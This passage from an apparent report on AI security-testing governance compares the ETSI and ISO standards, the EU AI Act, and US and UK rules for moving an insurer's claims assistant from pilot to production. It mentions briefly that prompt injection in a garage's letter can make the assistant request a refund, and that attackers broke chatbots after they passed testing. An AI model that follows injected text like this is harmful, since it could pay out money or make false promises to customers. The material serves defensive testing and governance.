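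The standard refers readers to TS 104 216 for assessing whether a system conforms. That document was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov. It can set out what evidence an assessor should accept, but it can't turn a recommendation into a requirement. It could still help by specifying dated evidence, such as an inventory that predates the test report.

EN 304 223 is a better starting point for the insurer than ETSI's 2024 report on security testing of AI, TR 104 066, because the standard's testing provisions cover applications and systems as well as models. TR 104 066 left out integration testing, which examines how a component behaves once connected to the rest of a system. Integration is most of what the insurer needs to test, because it can't examine the inside of its hosted model and its main safeguards are in the connector and the payment program. The guide still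 cites TR 104 066 as a reference for testing before deployment.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can certify the organisation against it, but the certificate is no evidence that a particular assistant is secure.

Three groups of controls in the annex of ISO/IEC 42001 are relevant to the move to production, covering verification, deployment and suppliers. The organisation has to define and document how it will verify an AI system, and specify criteria for using those checks. It has to write a deployment plan and make sure that the system meets the appropriate requirements before deployment. The accompanying guidance calls these requirements release criteria, and its examples include tests to pass and management sign-offs. The organisation also needs a process to make sure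 that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI, and it has to divide responsibilities among itself, its suppliers and its customers. It may leave out a control if it can justify doing so.

ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has the condition that EN 304 223 lacks, but it leaves the content to the organisation, so one with vague release criteria could pass an audit. An insurer using both standards could attach the ETSI content to the ISO controls. The verification control is particularly useful because it calls for criteria for using a test, and the insurer can make a complete readiness record one of them. The test could then not start until the record was complete, a condition neither standard imposes by itself.

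### When a test goes out of date

A retest trigger is a change to the system that makes an earlier security test out of date. Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends that Developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but ETSI doesn't define "major". Provision 5.1.3-1.1, by contrast, requires organisations to repeat their threat modelling whenever they add or change a setting.

If the insurer raised its refund ceiling from £200 to £500, it would have to reassess the threats. Whether it should also repeat the test would depend on whether someone considered the change major. An engineer editing a number in a configuration file probably wouldn't, even though the change more than doubles what an attacker can gain from one refund.

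The guide gives examples of both kinds of change. Enabling user feedback in a chatbot calls for reassessing the threats, while a new major version of the underlying model calls for automated tests of the guardrails. The guide also recommends logging every change to a system prompt and alerting administrators when somebody edits a prompt that contains guardrails. Without such a log, nobody can tell whether the assistant in use is still the one that passed testing.

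The readiness record gives a simpler rule for when to retest than whether a change is "major". If a change makes any line of the record untrue, the insurer retests what that line describes. It also retests after any edit to the system prompt, because two of its boundaries depend on how the model responds to that prompt.

| Change | What the insurer retests |
|---|---|
| New model version, including a replacement chosen by the host | All three behavioural boundaries, in full |
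| Edit to the system prompt | False promises and injected requests, with a saved set of 300 conversations |
| New tool, or a higher refund limit | The limits on that action, and injected requests |
| New data source, or a change to the connector or its database account | The permission check, with planted markers |
| New or changed supplier | The supplier's credential and the network trial |
| Nothing for 12 months | Everything, with new attacks |

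The last row is there because attackers improve even when the assistant stays the same. Its interval matches the annual penetration test in the guide's chatbot example.

Going live triggers most of the table at once, because the insurer adds tools, live data and suppliers on the same day.

### One gate or continuous testing

Some organisations test a system once, as a gate before release, while others test continuously, with a program that replays attacks whenever the code changes. ETSI's guide recommends elements of both. The guide's example chatbot undergoes an independent penetration test before deployment and has automated tests in its development pipeline. A separate ETSI working group on testing lists continuous conformity assessment among its tasks.

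The argument for a gate is that a named person must approve or refuse a fixed version of the system at a fixed point, after an outside tester has had time to try something new. If testing never ends, a team can release first and promise to deal with the findings later. Automated tests also mostly repeat known attacks, which, as Zou argues, can give a false sense of security.

The argument for continuous testing is that the result of a gate test starts to become outdated immediately. A user broke NVISO's chatbot two days after it had passed its tests. Prompts, connectors and hosted models can all change within weeks, and an annual test would miss nearly all of those changes.

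The insurer can't repeat the full test each time because, by its own figures, the test for false promises alone takes about five days. If it edited the system prompt every week, testing would take up most of the time between edits. The saved set of 300 conversations takes about 12 hours, so it can run overnight.

A set that small will catch large mistakes but miss many small ones. If an edit raised the breach rate to 2% of attempts, 300 independent attempts would have a 99.8% chance of revealing it. If the edit raised the rate to 0.3%, three times what the insurer tolerates, the chance would be only about 59%. The set also produces false alarms. An assistant with an acceptable rate of 0.05% would still show at least one breach in about 14% of overnight runs.

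As with the full test, the insurer therefore needs to decide before the first run how it will respond to a breach. It could withdraw the edit or run the larger version of the full test, which allows for one breach.

Saved conversations also become less useful as tests as the team learns them. An engineer who rewrites the prompt until all 300 pass may have fixed only those 300, so the outside tester should withhold some attacks from the team.

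The sensible arrangement for the insurer is a gate before the first launch and another whenever it changes the model or adds a tool or data source. Automated tests can cover the periods in between. They are a poor replacement for the gate, but an organisation could try to use them as one and still claim to conform to EN 304 223, because the standard recommends independent testers without requiring them.

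### CREST's accreditation

Organisations have had little evidence of an independent testing firm's skills beyond the firm's own claims. On 25 August 2026 CREST launched an accreditation called Security Testing of AI, for firms that test systems built on generative AI. Tarre reports that CREST assesses each firm's technical expertise, staff competence, methods and tools, and quality controls, as well as how it identifies AI-specific risks and the evidence behind its conclusions.

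Applicants must hold CREST's existing penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. The scheme is open to firms that are not yet CREST members, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*.

Buyers could easily confuse this accreditation with one that CREST introduced four weeks earlier, in July, which covers how a firm uses AI in its own work (Simpson, 2026). A firm could hold the July accreditation because it uses AI responsibly to test ordinary websites, and have no experience of attacking an AI agent. More than 50 members had already started the July process when it opened, so buyers may see that accreditation more often for a while. The insurer should ask for the August accreditation by name.

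CREST's August accreditation helps in judging whether a tester can find a prompt injection in a garage's letter, and the July one whether the tester might paste the insurer's prompt logs into an outside AI service. In CREST's research, 69% of penetration testing providers already used AI, and 85% expected clients to demand more openness about it.

CREST's announcement and the press accounts describe what the testing firm has to prove, but they don't mention anything the client has to supply or any rule for agreeing the scope. The accreditation may still affect both, because CREST expects a test to cover the whole system, including its instructions, data sources, memory, tools, the software that coordinates them, and other systems that act on the output. A tester can't cover all of that with only the address of a chat window, so a good firm will ask for the rest, and a client without a readiness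 record will have to compile one while the tester waits.

However, CREST's accreditation of a tester doesn't ensure that the client gives the tester correct information. If the insurer's developer had told an accredited tester that the database account was read-only, the tester might have believed it and tested other things instead.

It is too early to know whether accredited firms find more problems than others. The scheme was six weeks old in early October 2026, and the firms that praised it in the press were CREST members, at least one of which planned to apply for accreditation. For now, accreditation is a reasonable way to narrow a list of firms. The insurer should still ask who will do the work, which AI agents they have attacked before, and whether it can see a redacted report.

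The insurer's record also has two omissions when compared with CREST's list. It describes the limits in the system prompt but doesn't include the prompt itself, and it lists the assistant's components but not the order in which they pass data to one another. Information of this second kind helped Advai refine its attacks on CheckMate. The insurer adds the full prompt and a one-page diagram of the data flow, and dates both so that later edits can be spotted.

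## How the EU AI Act and government rules separate a pilot from live use

ETSI's standard requires a security test before deployment but doesn't define deployment, so the insurer has to decide whether its pilot counts as deployment. The EU AI Act defines when a system goes into use, and most of the Act's duties start then. But it has no separate category for pilots and no exemption for systems with few users.

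The Act also covers organisations outside the EU when people use their system's output inside the EU. If some of the insurer's policyholders live in Ireland, the assistant's replies to them bring the insurer within the Act.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended text.

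### Where a pilot stands under the Act

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on an AI system before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. A provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for its own first use. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation.

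In the insurer's pilot, staff check each draft and send it, so real customers receive text that the assistant wrote. That looks like own use for the intended purpose, which would mean that the insurer put the assistant into service on the first day of the pilot. The staff check doesn't change this, because the definition of putting into service concerns use, not autonomy. The exemption would probably have applied if the 40 staff had generated drafts from copied files and thrown them away.

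The consequences depend on whether the system is high-risk. High-risk systems are mainly safety components of certain regulated products and the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing for life and health insurance. An assistant that answers questions about claims and pays small refunds is probably not on the list. If it were, the insurer could still argue that it isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but would have to document that assessment before launch.

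For a system that is not high-risk, a live pilot probably counts as putting into service, because the special route for real-world tests covers only high-risk systems. This places few obligations on the insurer. It has to support its staff's understanding of AI, avoid the practices the Act bans, and follow the transparency rules in Article 50, which COBALT, a law firm, notes have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 50 matters more in production than in the pilot, because customers will then talk to the assistant directly and must be told that they are talking to an AI.

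### Testing a high-risk system on real people

If the insurer also built a tool to set prices for health cover, that tool would be high-risk. Article 60 would let the insurer test it on real customers without putting it into service, if the test met all eleven conditions. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, the EU created this route to speed up development, and added safeguards such as consent because the tests can affect people.

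| Condition | What Article 60 requires | What the insurer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A document covering objectives, method, places, people, timing and monitoring | Test prices for 500 new applicants in one country |
| Approval | The national market surveillance authority approves the plan. Silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law rules that out | Apply at least a month before the start |
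| Duration | No longer than necessary, with a limit of six months and one extension of up to six more | Plan for three months |
| Consent | Participants agree beforehand, after learning what the test involves and that they may refuse or leave | Give each applicant a dated copy |
| Oversight | Qualified people with the authority to do the job supervise the test | Have an underwriter review each price |
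| Reversal | People can effectively reverse or disregard the system's output | Treat each price as provisional |

The remaining conditions cover registration, a legal presence in the EU, data transfers, vulnerable people, and agreements with participating deployers. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their personal data to be deleted immediately. The provider has to report serious incidents, suspend the test if it can't reduce the danger immediately, and pay for damage where liability law requires it.

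None of the eleven conditions for a real-world test requires a security test. Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before launch, but the real-world test also happens before launch and could come first, so customers could be using the pricing tool before anyone has tried to attack it. Data protection law still requires the insurer to keep customers' details secure. The authority could refuse a plan that ignored security, although 30 days without a reply might count as approval.

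A real-world test also gives only weak evidence of how well the tool would withstand attackers. People who give informed consent to take part are less likely to be hostile than the public, and the insurer knows who they are. The test can show whether the tool sets fair prices and whether customers understand it, but the insurer still needs a separate security test.

A provider can instead test inside a regulatory sandbox, where a national authority agrees a plan with the provider and supervises the work. Authorities may not impose administrative fines under the Act on a participant that follows the plan and their guidance in good faith, though the participant remains liable for damage. At the end, the authority issues a report that the provider can use as evidence of compliance. Neither Singapore's sandbox nor the FCA's live testing offers a certificate, so this report may be more useful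 to a firm than taking part in either.

The Omnibus extended Article 60, which had covered only the uses in Annex III, to some of the regulated products in the Act's Annex I. It also added Article 60a, which lets member states set up similar tests for another group of products that now includes machinery.

### What a high-risk system needs before launch

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The insurer's limit of fewer than one false promise in 1,000 attempts is one such threshold. The provider sets the thresholds and must also judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider could pass its own test by choosing a lenient threshold, such as 5%, but an authority could dispute whether that threshold was appropriate.

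Under the same article, testing must ensure that the system meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. One of these, Article 15, requires a system to be resilient against outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Read together, the two articles in effect require a security test, although neither uses the term.

Article 15 lists types of attack that the provider has to address where appropriate, including poisoned training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't name prompt injection, but a letter that makes an assistant request a refund is an attempt to alter the assistant's output, so the general rule covers it. The measures have to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a provider can comply without claiming that no attack will ever succeed. That makes the rule easier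 to apply to a language model than ETSI's requirement that a system withstand attacks.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the pricing tool's host refused to negotiate, the insurer would have a legal problem as well as an unsatisfactory entry in the dependency register. The Commission may publish voluntary contract terms, which would help customers too small to write their own.

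A company can also become a provider without meaning to. If the insurer bought a general chatbot that was not high-risk and started using it to price health cover, it would take on all the provider's duties. The original supplier would have to hand over documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The insurer should therefore read the supplier's terms before it extends a successful pilot to a new task.

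The Act requires a provider to choose its metrics before testing, but lets it finish the technical documentation at any time before launch. The pricing tool's testers could therefore start work before anyone had written down which database the tool's account can open. ETSI's standard also allows this.

After launch, a system needs a new formal assessment if it undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Turning a tool that drafts prices for staff into one that quotes them to customers would probably qualify. A new model version might not, if the provider had listed such updates in advance. The provider would still have to keep the tool secure throughout its life, so it would be unwise to skip the security test even if no new assessment is required.

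### The new dates

COBALT reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as the pricing tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

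The postponement covers the three sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set out the related duties. Article 60 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. A provider can therefore ask to test a high-risk system under strict conditions now, but could launch the same system before December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

Systems already in use on the relevant date can stay in use without meeting the new requirements until their design changes significantly. The insurer would qualify for this grace period by putting the pricing tool into service in November 2027, but not by running an Article 60 test that month, because such a test doesn't count as putting into service. A firm might therefore launch early and price real people's health cover with a tool it hasn't finished testing.

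### What evidence Spain's guide expects

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to the cybersecurity part of Article 15, based on the country's pilot sandbox. The guide covers systems close to launch as well as those already in operation, and it explains much more fully than the Act does what a provider should be able to show. It comes from a regulator but isn't binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the Omnibus.

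The provider starts with one inventory of the system's assets, such as its data, model, tools and processes, and another of the actors who deal with them and the permissions each should have. The provider then matches actors to assets, identifies each asset's weak points, chooses controls, and builds a threat model. AESIA also recommends recording who is responsible for each item and who must be consulted.

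In one worked example, a small company provides a system that helps public bodies decide on grants of aid. The company records the matrix of assets and actors in ordinary office software and shares it on an internal wiki. This suggests that a small firm could produce most of this evidence without buying anything.

In the other example, a system records work attendance with biometric data. Its provider scans each new release for vulnerabilities, reviews security every quarter and has an outside audit every year. The guide also recommends that one team build the model and another attack it, with differing amounts of inside knowledge.

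This would give the insurer much of what it needs for a readiness record, since the matrix resembles its tables of data and actions. But the actors in the grants example are the provider's own staff, such as data scientists, developers and salespeople. A table built the same way for the insurer's assistant would leave out the garages and solicitors who write to its claim files, so the insurer would have to add them.

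The guide's advice on data also focuses on attackers who tamper with training data. That is a serious risk for a company that trains a face recognition model, but the advice is of little use to the insurer, which trained no model.

### US federal rules

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI. These rules don't bind private companies, but they deal with pilots more directly than the EU AI Act does. OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

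Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must run tests that reflect the results it expects in real use and prepare a plan to reduce the risks. It must also complete an impact assessment, which includes an independent review within the agency and the signature of an official who accepts the risk. An agency that can't see a vendor's code or model must test in other ways, for example by querying the service and studying its answers. The insurer is in the same position with its hosted model.

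A pilot can be exempt from these practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. Where possible, the agency should still follow the practices and let people choose whether to take part.

The EU and US treat pilots in opposite ways. Article 60 adds conditions when a high-risk system is tested with real people, while M-25-21 removes most conditions if the trial is small and short. The American approach lets an agency learn whether a tool is useful before spending months on paperwork, but a person wrongly refused a benefit during a pilot suffers the same harm as one refused afterwards. The exemption also depends on someone enforcing the limits on scale and duration, since successful pilots tend to grow. OMB replaced the memorandum's predecessor, M-24-10, after about a year, so an agency should confirm that M-25-21 still applies before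 relying on it.

Security rules are separate, so a pilot exempt from M-25-21 normally still needs an authorisation to operate, which is a senior official's written decision to let a system run and accept the remaining risk. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the process in its Risk Management Framework for information systems, which is not the same as its framework for AI.

The process starts with the authorisation boundary, which defines the components that the decision will cover. The system's owner then rates how much harm a breach would do, selects security controls to match, and describes them in a security plan. The authorising official or a delegate reviews and approves the plan. Assessors test the controls against it and report any weaknesses. The official then authorises the system or refuses to.

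Of the regimes here, this one comes closest to requiring a readiness record, because somebody senior has to approve a description of the system before the assessment starts. If the insurer were a federal agency, it would have had to list the connector's database account in the plan. Someone might then have noticed months earlier that the account could change and delete records.

A boundary can also exclude a component that needs testing. Systems with their own authorisation stay outside the boundary, even when they exchange data with the system under assessment. If the insurer had drawn its boundary around the chat software and treated the payment program as a separate system, the assessors might never have sent the program two simultaneous refund requests. The controls require agencies to manage such connections through agreements, but having an agreement doesn't mean the connection has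 been tested.

Significant changes can require a new authorisation, and agencies monitor the controls between authorisations. The Department of Defense also grants interim authorisations to test, which let a team use a live environment or live data for a limited time under written conditions. These fit a stricter definition of a pilot than OMB's because they expire and cover only testing.

### NIST's framework for AI and its security overlays

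NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and applies to any organisation. It divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation evaluates the system's security and resilience and documents the result. Under "manage", it decides whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed.

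The framework makes going live an explicit decision that somebody can refuse. It says that if the risks are unacceptable, deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them. But it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, and it doesn't set out what a security tester needs to know.

NIST's newer work on security overlays is more specific. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed separate overlays for organisations that use generative AI, use or adapt predictive models, run a single AI agent, run several agents together, or develop AI.

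This split matches the insurer's move from pilot to production. The insurer could compare the overlays for generative AI and for a single agent, and treat the difference as a list of controls to add before going live. The overlays only help it choose controls, and the authorising official, or whoever has that role in a private company, still decides whether to deploy.

### The UK government's testing framework

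The UK's cross-government testing community has written a framework for departments that build or buy AI. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) presents it as a shared baseline that departments can adapt. The framework follows a system from planning to monitoring in seven stages, and adds nine modules that describe the kinds of test to run.

Security is one of the quality attributes that departments should check. The framework suggests penetration tests on the AI's interfaces and checks on data leakage, log-ins and permissions. Another module covers how the system behaves under stress, uncertainty or attack. The amount of testing depends on the risk, so a tool that corrects typing errors needs less than one that diagnoses illness.

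Pilots appear in the validation stage, which also includes most of the testing before release. Boban treats a pilot mainly as a way to collect users' views, for example how many completed a task and how satisfied they were. This feedback is useful but reveals little about security, because a missing permission check would not bother the insurer's staff. The framework also sets no order for the security test and the pilot within that stage.

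After the pilot, the testing stage ends with a report that recommends going ahead, going ahead with conditions, or reworking the system. Those who govern the project must explicitly accept any remaining ethical or safety problem that is not fixed. An operational acceptance test then checks that staff can override the system, undo its actions and shut it down. One suggested measure is the average time a full shutdown takes.

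In a rehearsal, the insurer disconnected its test copy in four minutes, but it has not tried this with the live system, where 300,000 customers might be using the assistant and refunds might be half complete. An operational acceptance test would require the insurer to rehearse disconnecting the live system.

Before launch, a deployment checklist records that someone has signed off the security review, and a form or minutes record who approved the release. After launch, departments retest whenever the data, model or surrounding software changes, and the people who govern the project give their approval again.

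This separates the evidence from the decision, as Bousetouane's index does. Departments set performance targets and log risks during planning, but the framework's weakness is that it has no single document that a security tester must receive before starting. A team could also complete the checklist's security line by testing only the chat window.

### The regimes compared

The FCA's AI Live Testing is not in this table, because firms apply to join it and it doesn't replace any of these rules.

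| Regime | What counts as a pilot | What must exist before testing | Who signs | What triggers a new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No such category. A test on real people needs Article 60 or a sandbox | Metrics and thresholds. For a test on real people, also an approved plan and consent | The provider declares that the system conforms. An authority approves real-world tests | A substantial modification requires a new assessment |
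| US memorandum M-25-21, high-impact AI | A use limited in scale and duration, which the chief AI officer certifies and tracks | No fixed list. Testing must reflect expected real-world results | The official who accepts the risk | The agency's own schedule for reassessment |
| US authorisation to operate | No general exemption for pilots | A boundary and an approved security plan | The authorising official | A significant change, or a finding from monitoring |
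| NIST's AI framework | Not defined | The organisation's own risk tolerance | Whoever the organisation chooses | The organisation's own monitoring |
| UK government testing framework | A trial with users during validation | Risk register and performance targets | The project's governance group | A change to data, model or software |

The EU AI Act draws the clearest legal line between testing and use, but the line depends on what happens to the output, not on whether anyone has tested the system's security. The authorisation to operate puts the steps in the best order. Neither the US rules nor the UK framework binds a private insurer in the UK, so it can copy the parts that work.

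### The insurer's release entry

Comparing the "who signs" column with its own readiness record, the insurer finds a gap. The record names who approves a refund, who can stop the test and who accepted the risk of the model host, but nobody who may decide that the assistant goes live. It also gives no date on which the pilot ends. The insurer adds this entry:

> The pilot ends on 30 November. Until the chief operating officer signs this record, customers may not use the assistant directly, and it may not hold live credentials. Before signing, she will read the test report, including every open finding. Her approval covers only the components in the attached diagram. If any line of this record becomes untrue, her approval is suspended until somebody has retested what that line describes.

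The end date comes from the American idea of a limited pilot, and the diagram serves as an authorisation boundary. The project's leader doesn't sign, because she has promised the board a launch date and would be approving her own team's work. The insurer also makes the database and payment administrators responsible for issuing the live credentials, and tells them not to do so without the signed record. Otherwise, a team in a hurry could launch the assistant without that record.
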